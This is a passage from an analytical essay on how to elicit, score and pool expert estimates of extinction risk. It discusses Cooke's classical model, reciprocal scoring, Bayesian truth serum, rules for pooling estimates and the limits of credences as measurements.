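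Those wins came from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, the weighted combinations had a lower average calibration score than the plain average (0.43 compared with 0.54) but were considerably more informative. That may be a good trade for an engineer who needs a usable range, but it is less attractive for extinction, where the main worry is that experts are too sure of themselves.

The weights also did little to make the central estimates more accurate. A simple average of the experts' middle estimates typically missed the true value by 1.65 times as much as a weighted combination of their full ranges, and by 1.46 times as much as an unweighted one. On the ground beef question, the average of the middle estimates was 533, while both combinations of full ranges had medians close to the true value of 200. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts how unsure they were,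 and the weights reduced the remaining error by only about a tenth.

In an early study of ice sheets that used the model, ten experts answered 11 seed questions. The weighted combination scored 0.62 on those questions and the plain average 0.25. But the weighted combination's scores were identical to those of the best single expert, which suggests that this person received all the weight. When Colson and Cooke held back a fifth of the questions, the weighted combination scored about 12% lower than the plain average. In 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published results from a later panel with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, which makes it easier to tell good experts from lucky ones. Nobody can check sea-level or extinction forecasts for decades, but for sea level there are plenty of ice-sheet measurements from which to write seed questions.

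### Are the differences between experts just luck?

The expert who scored best may only have been lucky. *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?* (Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke, 2021) tests this idea, called the random expert hypothesis, by scrambling the panels. For each seed question, a computer randomly shuffles the answers among the experts, so that each imaginary expert ends up with a mixture of different people's answers. If only luck separates the experts, scores should vary as widely in the scrambled panels as in the real ones.

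Scrambling A and B would give each a mix of wide and narrow ranges. Each would typically miss about four of the ten true values and get a calibration score of around 0.1, so most of the large difference between them would disappear. Cooke and colleagues found the same in real panels, using 530 experts and 580 seed questions from 49 studies. The probability of luck producing the differences they observed was between one in a million and one in a trillion, depending on the measure.

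So experts differ consistently, at least within one session, but not necessarily in how much they know about the subject. A and B give the same middle estimates, so in that sense they know equally much, but a scrambling test with enough questions would still separate them because B habitually gives narrow ranges. An analyst who needs a range for the number of contaminated beef samples therefore has good reason to give B less weight, but this is not a reason to trust A's estimate of the chance of extinction over B's.

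### What could stand in for extinction?

The classical model assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the real ones. O'Hagan (2019) says in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that analysts therefore choose seed questions as similar to the real ones as they can. He also warns about general-knowledge questions, such as how long a river is, because researchers may unconsciously pick ones with surprising answers. Experts who miss those would look more overconfident than they are.

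An analyst can reasonably test whether experts know particular parts of a subject by asking questions whose answers can be checked. For an engineered pandemic, she could ask how many people a recent outbreak infected, how many accidents a country's laboratories reported last year, or how long a new vaccine took to pass its trials. For nuclear war, she could ask about false alarms in records that a government is about to declassify, and for AI, about next year's benchmark scores. None of these questions tests whether an expert can judge how likely it is that public health measures would fail everywhere at once, or that isolated survivors would be unable to recover.

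An analyst could still use the model for parts of a catastrophe that resemble events on record. For example, she might weight epidemiologists by their answers to questions about past outbreaks when estimating how fast a new disease would spread. She would need another basis for the remaining steps, which people disagree about most.

Questions about percentiles also test a different part of the probability scale from the one extinction estimates use. O'Hagan asked people on his training courses to imagine driving a customer 22 miles to Heathrow airport, which usually takes 33 minutes. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident of not exceeding, and others gave one they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes, so they seem to have treated 95% as meaning "very likely". Practice with seed questions might teach experts what 95% means, but to estimate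 extinction risk they must distinguish 99% from 99.99%.

Extinction is also a yes-or-no event, while the model scores ranges for measurable quantities. The analyst would have to calculate weights from the ranges and apply them to probabilities, a step the tests on held-back questions did not cover.

Concentrating the weight on a few people also causes a problem. In 14 of the 33 studies, one version of the weighted combination had the same scores as the best expert, as with the ice sheets. That does little harm when the experts' estimates are fairly close, but the XPT's estimates for extinction from AI were extremely far apart. If the organisers had used the XPT's short-range questions as seeds and one participant had received all the weight, the final figure would have been that person's estimate. Because accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk,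 that estimate could have been almost anything.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to score forecasts without a known answer. An organiser recruits forecasters with good track records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate with each other. Forecasters earn more the closer their forecasts are to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea as a Schelling point, an answer people converge on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If all forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, they should converge on the most accurate answer they can find.

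Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all write zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they settle on any of these answers, nobody gains by changing theirs alone, so the prize does not guarantee that anyone will do the modelling.

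Now suppose Anna always does the work, and Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster does. They can win only by matching her, so they have to do the work too, provided they also believe that everyone who works hard will reach the same answer.

The method therefore assumes that effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that they have no easier way to predict each other than by working out the truth. The mathematical model behind the method builds in the first assumption by giving each forecaster an independent, unbiased signal that becomes more precise with effort.

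If the forecasters share a bias, the method can't detect it. Let $\theta$ be the true answer, $b$ an error that everyone shares and $\varepsilon_i$ the individual error of forecaster $i$. If there are many forecasters, their individual errors average out, and the distance between one forecast and the average is

$$(\theta + b + \varepsilon_i) - (\theta + b) = \varepsilon_i.$$

The score penalises forecasters only for their individual errors, because an error they all share cancels out. If all but one forecaster overestimate the risk of extinction tenfold because they have read the same books, the one who avoids the mistake will get the worst score.

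Forecasters with private information have a similar problem. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who finds a useful article in an uncommon language. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it too, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. If each has a 1% chance, it is 60%. Even if one of them finds it, the first forecaster is scored against that team's median. Using the article therefore improves the score only if the person who found it persuades many teammates, and people in the XPT rarely persuaded each other of anything.

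### A test with known answers

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 members of the public. Participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including the oil price, new COVID-19 cases in India and the temperature in New York. In one group, the researchers offered $100 to the five most accurate people. In another, they offered the same prize to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group had a lottery with no reward for accuracy.

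The median participant paid for accuracy beat the median control participant, who was not paid for accuracy, by 0.19 standard deviations. The median participant paid for matching the superforecasters, a method called reciprocal scoring, beat the control by 0.18. On a measure that used people's full ranges as well as their central estimates, the advantages were 0.29 and 0.19. Reciprocal scoring therefore did slightly worse than paying for accuracy but better than the control.

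The result is less reassuring for forecasts of extinction. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on real outcomes, so participants in the reciprocal group could assume that the panel wanted to be accurate. In a tournament about extinction, the two sides are predicting each other's forecasts, and neither ever sees an outcome that could show it was wrong.

The participants also couldn't look up the panel's forecasts, and they seem to have guessed them poorly. For new cases in India, the superforecasters' median was about 75,000, while the median was 122,000 among people paid to match it and 118,000 among people paid for accuracy. Those trying to predict the superforecasters probably estimated the answer themselves, as the others did. The method is designed to encourage this, but the experiment can't show what people would do if they had an easier way to predict the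 panel's forecasts.

### Agreement about COVID-19

In August 2020, the researchers tried the method on questions that nobody could fully check. Two teams, each of about a dozen forecasters with strong records, estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how that number would change under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The forecasters had two weeks and worked alone for the first four days.

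The teams agreed closely on which policies would save the most lives in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy and a $20 billion vaccine prize as the least effective for that year. Part of their ranking matches later research, such as a European study that found bans on large gatherings had relatively little effect. Later evidence for stay-at-home orders was weaker, although many of the orders in those studies were less strict than the one the forecasters considered.

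The forecasts of total deaths were easier to check, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died, which was within the forecasters' stated range, near their 75th percentile. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The two teams never communicated, yet they agreed on how policies ranked and were both too optimistic about the epidemic. They could read the same published models and news reports, which may explain both the agreement and the error.

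After the tournament, 12 of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. A difference of that size would turn a believed 1% chance of extinction into a reported 1.15%, which would hardly matter when groups differ by a factor of six. But for most of the policies, these forecasters had no well-known median to copy, so they may have had little temptation to report something they didn't believe.

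### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for agreeing with the majority. In 2004, the economist Drazen Prelec proposed a method called Bayesian truth serum that can reward a minority instead. Respondents give their own answer and estimate what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

Suppose an organiser asks 100 experts whether the chance of extinction by 2100 is at least 1%, and 40 say yes. Those 40 predict that 35% of the group will say yes, while the other 60 predict 20%. The method combines these predictions with a geometric mean, which is about 25% for yes and 74% for no. The score for an answer is

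$$\ln\frac{\text{actual share}}{\text{predicted share}},$$

so people who said yes get $\ln(0.40/0.25) \approx 0.47$ and people who said no get $\ln(0.60/0.74) \approx -0.20$. The minority wins because its answer was more common than people expected. Respondents can also earn points for accurate predictions about the group, and here the people who said yes do better on that too.

The method encourages honesty because people tend to take their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will usually expect more people to share that belief than a sceptic would. She should therefore expect her real opinion to be more common than the group predicts, and expect to score best by reporting it. The proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same background beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned. Karger and colleagues cite a study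 by Frank and colleagues in which the method made people more honest in online surveys.

But an honest answer can still be wrong. If a popular film made many experts privately more afraid of AI, and each thought that few others felt the same, their answer would be more common than they expected and would score well, whether or not the film was realistic. Bayesian truth serum is a good way to get respondents to reveal unfashionable opinions, but it gives no independent evidence about extinction.

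### Who predicted others best in the XPT?

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the XPT participants who were best at predicting the others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This does not by itself establish that the most perceptive participants were the least worried, or that the lower estimates are more likely to be right.

The same pattern could arise without any difference in skill. Suppose the median estimate of some group is 1%, and every participant guesses that it is halfway between its true value and their own estimate. Someone who believes the risk is 21% will guess 11% and miss by ten percentage points. Someone who believes it is practically zero will guess 0.5% and miss by half a point, which is the most that anyone below the median can miss by.

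Measuring errors as ratios could reverse the result. If the figure people are trying to guess is 1%, and their guesses fall halfway between it and their own belief on a logarithmic scale, someone who believes the risk is 21% will guess about 4.6%, nearly five times too high. Someone who believes it is one in a million will guess 0.01%, a hundred times too low. The apparent link between insight and optimism may therefore depend on how the organisers measured the errors.

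The superforecasters may also account for part of the pattern. They gave lower estimates than the experts, and many had forecasting experience in common, which could have made it easier for them to predict each other. Comparing participants within each group would remove that advantage. A better check would be to measure how well people predict others' forecasts on unrelated subjects, such as oil prices, and see whether the best predictors are less worried about extinction.

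Karger and colleagues also found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how high others' long-range estimates would be. Some of this could be reasonable, because a person who finds an argument convincing has some reason to think that others will too. Prelec's method relies on this tendency. But by the end of the tournament, participants had spent months reading each other's reasons, so they should have learned little more about the group from their own opinions. The overestimate suggests that the worried participants misjudged how persuasive their arguments were. This counts against their judgement of other people, but it is only indirect evidence about their judgement of AI.

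The institute is testing whether skill at predicting others' forecasts is an early sign of accurate long-range forecasting. The evidence so far gives some reason for doubt. Participants who predicted others' forecasts well tended to be less worried, but those who were more accurate on the 38 resolved questions showed no such tendency. That would be surprising if the two measures captured the same skill, but both are noisy and could still be related. Karger and colleagues recommended reciprocal scoring in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* but allowed that the benefits might be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

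### Conformity and published medians

Critics can reasonably object that reciprocal scoring pays people to conform. In the mathematical model, forecasters care about being right as well as about the prize. If the weight on the truth is $\alpha$ and the weight on matching others is $\pi$, the best forecast is

$$\frac{\alpha \times \text{own estimate} + \pi \times \text{expected average of the others}}{\alpha + \pi}.$$

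If a forecaster's own research is her only guide to what others think, her estimate of the risk is also her best guess at theirs, so she reports what she believes. But she might believe the risk is 0.1% and have read that the typical estimate is 5%. If the prize matters nine times as much to her as reporting her own belief, she should report about 4.5%. If everyone reasons this way, the published figure will persist even though nobody's research supports it.

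The XPT partly avoided this by having participants give their own probabilities separately from their predictions about others. A participant could give 0.1% as her own probability and predict that others would say 5%, without losing any prize money. But the prize for predicting others gave her no direct reason to think hard about her own answer. She might also have moved her answer towards those of the others to avoid looking foolish in front of her team.

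The XPT's background material gave participants some earlier estimates. Since the results came out, the easiest way to predict the estimates of experts and superforecasters has been to look up their medians from 2022. If a new tournament with reciprocal scoring produced medians of 6% and 1% again, the new forecasters might have reached the same conclusions independently, or they might only have read about the earlier results.

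Researchers could measure the effect with questions that will resolve within weeks. They could show half the participants a made-up median from an earlier survey, and within each half pay some people for accuracy and others for predicting the group's forecasts. If the made-up median shifted the forecasts of people paid to predict the group much more than those of people paid for accuracy, reciprocal scoring would be unreliable wherever a well-known estimate exists. For new questions, organisers could avoid the problem by keeping every median secret until the tournament ended. They can't do that for extinction by 2100, because the XPT's figures are already public.

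## How should conflicting estimates be combined?

Suppose five experts put the chance of human extinction this century at 50%, 10%, 3%, 0.1% and 0.0001%. A minister who consults all five will probably want one number, so someone has to pool the estimates, which means combining them into a single probability by a rule. Three common rules give 12.6%, 3% and 0.5%.

The 12.6% is the arithmetic mean, the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts:

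$$\bar p = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n}.$$

The 3% is the median, the middle answer when the analyst puts them in order. If $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$th smallest answer, the median is

$$p_{((n+1)/2)} \text{ for odd } n, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_{(n/2)} + p_{(n/2+1)}\right) \text{ for even } n.$$

The 0.5% is the geometric mean of odds. The analyst turns each probability into odds, $o_i = p_i/(1-p_i)$, so that 50% becomes 1 and 10% becomes 1/9. She then multiplies the odds together, takes the $n$th root and converts the result back into a probability:

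$$o = (o_1 \times o_2 \times \dots \times o_n)^{1/n}, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}.$$

The table shows what happens when one expert leaves the panel or changes an answer.

| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five experts | 12.6% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Without the expert who said 0.0001% | 15.8% | 6.5% | 4.1% |
| Without the expert who said 50% | 3.3% | 1.55% | 0.14% |
| With 0 in place of 0.0001% | 12.6% | 3% | 0 |

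The expert who said 50% contributes 10 of the mean's 12.6 percentage points. Changing the lowest answer from one in a million to one in a billion has almost no effect on the mean, but it cuts the result under the geometric rule from 0.5% to 0.13%. Under that rule, a single answer of zero makes the result zero, even if everyone else is nearly certain of disaster.

Some XPT participants answered exactly zero, so an analyst applying the geometric rule to the tournament's data would have to drop those people or replace their zeros. In the example, replacing the zero with one in a billion gives 0.13% and replacing it with one in a trillion gives 0.03%, so the result depends heavily on the analyst's choice of replacement.

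The median does not depend on how extreme the outer answers are. If the first expert said 99%, the median would still be 3%. But the median can change a lot when the panel gains or loses a member, as in the table's second row.

### Why do the experts disagree?

*Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a case where the mean is exactly right. One expert has taken all the evidence into account, the others add nothing useful, and the analyst has no idea which expert is which. Each of the five then has a 20% chance of being right, so the probability of extinction is the mean of their answers, 12.6%. If she thought the expert who said 50% had only a 1% chance of being right and the other four were equally likely to be, she should say 3.7%.

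A reader replied with a lottery example. Nine people say that a random ticket has one chance in 100 million, and a tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make tickets look like a good investment. Another reader answered with a case where the outlier is right. Ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine look at the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten.

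The numbers are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the numbers can give the right answer in both. An analyst who pools extinction estimates has to decide whether the highest one resembles the lottery player's mistake or the database search.

### What each rule preserves

Statisticians have long compared pooling rules by asking which reasonable properties each one has. The standard survey is *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986). *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) explains a result from the early 1980s about two such properties. The first is that the pooled probability of each event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. The second is that when all the experts assign the same probabilities to every event, the pool does too. If there are more than two possible outcomes, only arithmetic means, weighted or unweighted,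 have both properties.

The first condition stops an organiser from changing the pooled chance of extinction by adding questions about other things. Unlike the geometric mean of odds, the mean also keeps probabilities consistent when they have to add up. The geometric mean's error can be large when the probabilities are small. Suppose one expert gives 10% to extinction from AI and 0.1% to extinction from nuclear war, and a second gives the reverse. Neither sees any other danger, so both put the total at 10.1%. The geometric mean of odds gives each cause about 1.04%, for a total of only 2.1%.

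An analyst can avoid the contradiction by pooling the full list of outcomes (AI, nuclear war and survival) and rescaling the results to add up to 100%, which gives a 2.2% chance of extinction. But if she had asked only about extinction, both experts would have said 10.1%, and the pooled estimate would have been the same. The estimate is therefore almost five times as high when she doesn't divide extinction by cause.

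The medians for separate risks don't have to add up to the median for the total risk. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, non-human causes and engineered pathogens add up to about 0.47%, less than half their median of 1% for extinction from all causes. Part of the gap could be due to the use of medians, but the superforecasters may also have had other dangers in mind, and the pathogen figure comes from a later survey.

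An advantage of the geometric rule is that, when experts agree on how strong new evidence is, it gives the same answer whether they update before or after their estimates are pooled. Suppose the five experts learn something that they all agree is ten times as likely if humanity is heading for extinction as if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, each should multiply their odds by ten. With the geometric rule, the analyst gets 4.8% whether she pools their new answers or updates the old pooled answer herself. With the mean, she gets 34% if the experts update first and 59% if she pools first. Dietrich and List point out that someone who controlled when the evidence came out could exploit this difference. The median also gives the same figure either way in this example, 24%, because multiplying everyone's odds by ten leaves the same expert in the middle.

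None of the three rules works well when a catastrophe is broken into steps, because the result depends on whether the analyst combines the experts' totals or their estimates for each step. Suppose a catastrophe takes two independent steps, and one expert gives each step a 90% chance while another gives each 10%. Their totals are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging their estimates for each step and then multiplying gives 25%. The geometric rule gives 17% when applied to the totals and 25% when applied to each step first.

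Relying mainly on each expert for their own subject is also difficult, because the resulting probabilities may not add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of two disasters will happen, a pandemic or an AI catastrophe. A virologist gives the pandemic 90%, and an AI researcher gives the AI catastrophe 90%. If the analyst uses each specialist's estimate for their own field, her probabilities add up to 180%. Dietrich and List show that a weighted mean can have this problem when the weights vary by subject. They conclude that the mean is defensible as a fair way to give everyone a say, but not as a way to make the best use of the experts' information.

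### What ordinary forecasts show

Readers who disagreed with *Average probabilities, not log odds* also pointed out that the mean tends to do worst on real forecasts. Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) pooled about 1,300 people's answers to 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds had a better Brier score than the mean or the median. On roughly 850 resolved Metaculus questions, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.130, the median 0.134 and the mean 0.138. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved all three scores by at least 0.013, so the weighting mattered more than the choice of rule.

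Those Metaculus forecasts could only range from 1% to 99%, so they can't show how to combine 0.1% with 0.0001%. The rules also give similar results when forecasters roughly agree. Luisa Rodriguez averaged four estimates of the annual chance of nuclear war, which ranged from 0.39% to 2.21%. The mean was 1.1%, and the geometric rule would have given 0.84%. For the five experts on extinction, the mean is 25 times the geometric result.

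The geometric rule's success may also not carry over to extinction estimates. One reader simulated experts who all watch the same evidence build up but stop watching at different times. Those who stop later know more, and their forecasts tend to be closer to 0% or 100%, so giving extreme forecasts extra influence improves the combined forecast. Elections and treaty negotiations may often work like this. But an expert who gives extinction a one-in-a-million chance hasn't seen a later stage of the evidence than one who says 10%. The expert with the lower estimate may have an excellent argument, or may just be using a tiny number to mean "no".

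Better data might not take long to collect. If analysts found 23 independent questions on which experts disagreed as widely as these five, and none of the events happened, they could reject 12.6% as too high at the usual 5% significance level. But it is hard to find questions on which one informed person says 50% and another says one in a million, and people might disagree about them for different reasons than they disagree about extinction.

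### Ten readers of the same three papers

Suppose ten experts each start out thinking that a disaster has a 1% chance. All of them read the same three papers, each of which contains independent evidence that triples the odds. Each expert's odds are now 27 to 99, or about 21%. The combined estimate should also be 21%, because there are only three pieces of evidence and each expert has already counted them all. An analyst who treated the ten estimates as independent would multiply the original odds by 27 ten times and wrongly conclude that the disaster was practically certain.

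Now suppose five of the experts read only the first two papers and the other five read only the last two. Everyone says 8.3%, so every kind of average is also 8.3%. The right answer is still 21%, because together the experts have read all three papers. An analyst can work this out if they know who read what, but not from the ten identical numbers alone. Dietrich and List say that when some experts share information and others don't, neither averaging nor simple multiplication is justified.

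A pooled estimate should sometimes go beyond what any expert said, because experts can hold independent evidence. Suppose engineers know that one in ten dams of a certain type has a serious flaw. Two inspectors carry out different, independent tests on one dam, and each concludes from their own test that the chance of a flaw is now 25%. Each test alone triples the odds of a flaw, from 1/9 to 1/3. Combining the tests triples the odds again, to 1, so the owner should believe there is a 50% chance of a flaw.

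In the second case, both inspectors read the report of a single test, and each again says 25%. The second opinion confirms that the first inspector interpreted the report sensibly, but it adds no evidence about the dam, so the owner should stay at 25%.

The starting point matters as much as independence. If half of all such dams had the flaw, two independent tests that each brought the probability down to 25% would together bring it down to 10%. The general formula for independent evidence and a shared starting point with odds $o_0$ is

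$$o = o_0 \times \frac{o_1}{o_0} \times \frac{o_2}{o_0} \times \dots \times \frac{o_n}{o_0}.$$

The five extinction experts presumably share much of their evidence, so the formula is not suitable for them, but it shows how much the pooled estimate could depend on the starting probability. If they had all started at 0.1% and found independent evidence, the pooled estimate would be 77%, whereas starting at 1% would make it 0.03%.

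Some forecasters correct for unshared evidence by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one, which pushes the result away from 50%. This improved the forecasts in Satopää's data. On the Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 barely changed the Brier score and worsened the logarithmic score. The same power would turn the five experts' geometric result of 0.5% into about one in 540,000. That would be a mistake if the experts had started below 0.5% and their evidence had raised their estimates.

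The correction for shared evidence can be just as large. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops a model in which the experts' errors can be correlated, and the combined estimate is very sensitive to that dependence. In a simple version, every expert is equally accurate and every pair of experts has errors with correlation $\rho$. Then $n$ experts are worth

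$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, ten experts are worth about 1.2 and a thousand are worth 1.25. Surveying more people with the same reading list makes the sampling error smaller but adds hardly any evidence about the risk.

### Treating each report as evidence

A Bayesian analyst doesn't average the reports at all. She starts with her own probability and treats what each expert says as an observation, much as a doctor treats a test result. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* calls this procedure supra-Bayesian. If $E$ is extinction and $r$ is the full set of reports, her new odds are

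$$\frac{P(E \mid r)}{P(\text{not } E \mid r)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not } E)} \times \frac{P(r \mid E)}{P(r \mid \text{not } E)}.$$

In principle this solves most of the problems above. The last fraction can allow for experts who have read the same papers, who exaggerate, or who answer 5% to every question. But to calculate it, she needs to know how likely the experts would be to give these answers if extinction were coming, and how likely if it weren't. A doctor can look up how often a test gives a false alarm, but nobody has a record of the estimates experts give when extinction is coming.

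Two analysts can apply Bayes' theorem correctly to the same five expert reports and reach different estimates. Suppose both start at a 1% probability of extinction. The first thinks that the two most worried experts have noticed a real danger, and that their answers together are four times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't. She thinks the two sceptics would be sceptical either way and learns nothing from the expert in the middle, so she moves up to 3.9%. The second thinks the worried experts would worry either way, but that the sceptics' answers together are four times as likely if humanity is safe, so he moves down to 0.25%.

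Two analysts who use the Bayesian method may trust different experts, and the method leaves them to decide whom to trust. In *Learning from Experts*, a survey of this approach and its rivals, Valsecchi (2018) notes that the result depends on how reliable the analyst expects the experts to be. Experts' scores on seed questions, whose answers the analyst already knows, could help to set those expectations for some parts of a catastrophe. Dietrich and List doubt that a group could agree on such a detailed model or say where it would come from. Still, analysts who use the method must state their assumptions about the experts, which a plain average would hide.

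### What calibration alone can establish

*Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) examines how far an analyst could avoid these judgements by using only experts she knows to be calibrated. In its example, two weather forecasters are both calibrated over a period that divides into three equal parts.

| | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
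| Forecaster 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| How often it rains | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The analyst can work out the bottom row without observing the weather. Forecaster 1 says 2/3 only in the last third, so it must rain on two-thirds of those days. Forecaster 2 says 1/3 in the middle and last thirds, so it must rain on one-third of those days taken together. The last third already accounts for all of that rain, so it never rains in the middle third, when both forecasters say 1/3.

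Averaging would discard this information. The mean, the median and the geometric rule all give 1/2 in the first and last thirds and 1/3 in the middle. These averages are not calibrated, even though the forecasters are.

The example is unusual because most patterns of calibrated forecasts are compatible with many different sets of true probabilities. For those patterns, Guo and colleagues look for the decision rule with the highest guaranteed payoff across all the compatible sets. When the forecasters are exactly calibrated, that guaranteed payoff is at least as high as the payoff from following the best single expert, but it can be lower than what an analyst could achieve if she knew how the experts had formed their opinions.

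For rare events, calibration can set only very loose limits on the true frequency when two forecasters disagree. Suppose a sceptic gives 1% to each of 1,000 questions, and a more worried forecaster gives 6% to each of her own 1,000. Both are perfectly calibrated, so ten events happen in the sceptic's set and 60 in the worried forecaster's. The two sets share 100 questions. All ten of the sceptic's events could be among those 100, or none could, because the worried forecaster's other 900 questions can supply the rest of her 60. When one says 1% and the other says 6%, the true frequency could therefore be anything from 0 to 10%, a range that extends above both forecasts. If the two sets were identical, the forecasters couldn't both be calibrated, because the same 1,000 questions can't produce both ten events and 60.

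Guo and colleagues also give a method for learning a good decision rule from a long series of forecasts without seeing the outcomes, provided the combinations of forecasts keep coming from the same distribution. This would help with extinction, where there are no outcomes to see, but the method assumes the experts are calibrated, and nobody has been able to check that for existential risks.

### Should anyone pool them?

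Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon who has spent decades eliciting experts' judgements for public policy, advises in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) that experts' estimates be shown separately, not combined, when the experts hold different models of how the world works. If two surveyors measure the same field and get slightly different areas, their average is probably better than either measurement. But if one engineer thinks a bridge will hold and another thinks it has a hidden crack, averaging their estimates of the chance of collapse hides their disagreement about whether the crack exists.

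In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of people who disagreed sharply about AI, the worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The mean is about 12.6% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.8%, but neither represents either group's view. Someone who saw only the pooled figure might think the participants were moderately concerned, and would miss the most useful finding, that the two groups expected different things to happen over the long run.

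Separate figures are also easier to update. Suppose an analyst gives the two groups equal weight, and then an event occurs that was nine times as likely under the worried group's view of AI as under the sceptics'. If neither group changes its estimate, she should give the worried group 90% of the weight, which raises the mean from 12.6% to 22.5%. She couldn't calculate this from the original 12.6% alone.

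The usual reply is that a government must either fund a programme or not, and officials who get five numbers with no guidance will combine them in their heads or pick the one they like. Morgan himself accepts that decisions can't always wait for better evidence, although he warns in his slides, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, that asking experts is not a cheap substitute for doing the science. Dietrich and List distinguish between a compromise and a consensus. The members of a committee can adopt a pooled figure as a compromise when they act for the committee, while keeping their own opinions.

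Sometimes the officials can avoid pooling by working out the best decision under each expert's estimate. If a safety measure is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 0.01%, four of the five experts' estimates support it, and only someone who trusts the fifth almost exclusively would reject it. If the measure is worth its cost only when the risk is above 1%, three of the five estimates support it. The mean and the median are then above the threshold, but the geometric rule gives a figure below it. In that case, whoever chooses the pooling rule in effect makes the decision, so the officials should see the five separate answers as well as the pooled one.

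## Can the numbers be used as if they had been measured?

An insurer works out what to charge by multiplying the frequency of accidents by the average cost of a claim. An official who uses an expert's estimate of extinction risk in the same way has to assume that the expert really believes the number, that other people should believe it too, and that it is precise enough to multiply.

### A bet nobody can collect

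Philosophers often explain a credence by how a person would bet. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. Someone whose credence in rain is 30% should be willing to buy it for anything under 30 cents and sell it for anything over that. On this view a credence is a disposition to act in certain ways, and a person can have one without ever having thought of a number.

This explanation doesn't work for extinction, because a ticket that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless however likely extinction is. Beard and colleagues note that Metaculus asks people to forecast extinction "in good faith", since it could never reward those who predicted it. They also mention a proposal for markets in something that would still be useful in a catastrophe, such as access to survival shelters. Prices for shelter places might reflect what people think about disasters that leave survivors, but not what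 they think about extinction, since a shelter is only useful if someone in it survives.

The sceptic could instead pay first. Suppose he gives a worried forecaster $100 in 2026, and she promises to repay a larger sum in 2050 if humanity still exists. If money earns 5% a year, $100 grows to about $323 by then. Someone who gives extinction by 2050 a 25% chance should be willing to promise up to $430, and someone who gives it 1% should be willing to promise up to $326. But if money earns 5.1%, even someone who thinks extinction impossible should be willing to promise up to $330. A bet like this could identify people who are very worried, but it can't measure a small credence.

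An interviewer can avoid payment by asking the forecaster to compare extinction with a lottery of known odds. The interviewer describes an urn with 1,000 balls, some of them red, and asks whether drawing a red ball at random is more likely than humanity going extinct by 2100. If the forecaster picks extinction when ten balls are red and the red ball when 50 are, the interviewer tries numbers in between until the forecaster can't choose. If that happens at 30 red balls, her credence is 3%. To make the choice feel real, the interviewer can add an imaginary oracle who will announce tomorrow whether humanity goes extinct by 2100, and ask whether the forecaster would rather win a holiday next week if the oracle says yes or if the ball is red.

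The urn method works only if the person answering has a stable opinion to report. The members of the public whose median answer fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the form of the question changed might well choose a different share of red balls for every urn. If so, their answers don't measure a belief they already held. Someone who chooses three red balls for an urn of 100 and later about 300 for an urn of 10,000 more plausibly believes the probability is 3%. A credence of one in a million requires an urn of a million balls, and few people have any feeling for the difference between one red ball and ten in an urn that size.

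### When to adopt someone else's number

A probability estimate can be sincere without giving anyone else a reason to believe it. Narayanan and Kapoor ask readers to imagine that the two of them had predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years. People would ask for the evidence rather than adopt the 80% figure.

Complete deference to an expert means that on learning that the expert's credence is $x$, you adopt $x$. If $X$ is extinction, then

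$$P(X \mid \text{the expert's credence in } X \text{ is } x) = x.$$

Höltgen mentions a similar rule for chances, which philosophers call the Principal Principle. Under this rule, once you learn the chance of an event, you should adopt it as your own degree of belief. Few people would dispute this for a fair die, but if you apply it to a person's opinion, you assume that she knows everything relevant that you know and is at least as good at judging what it implies.

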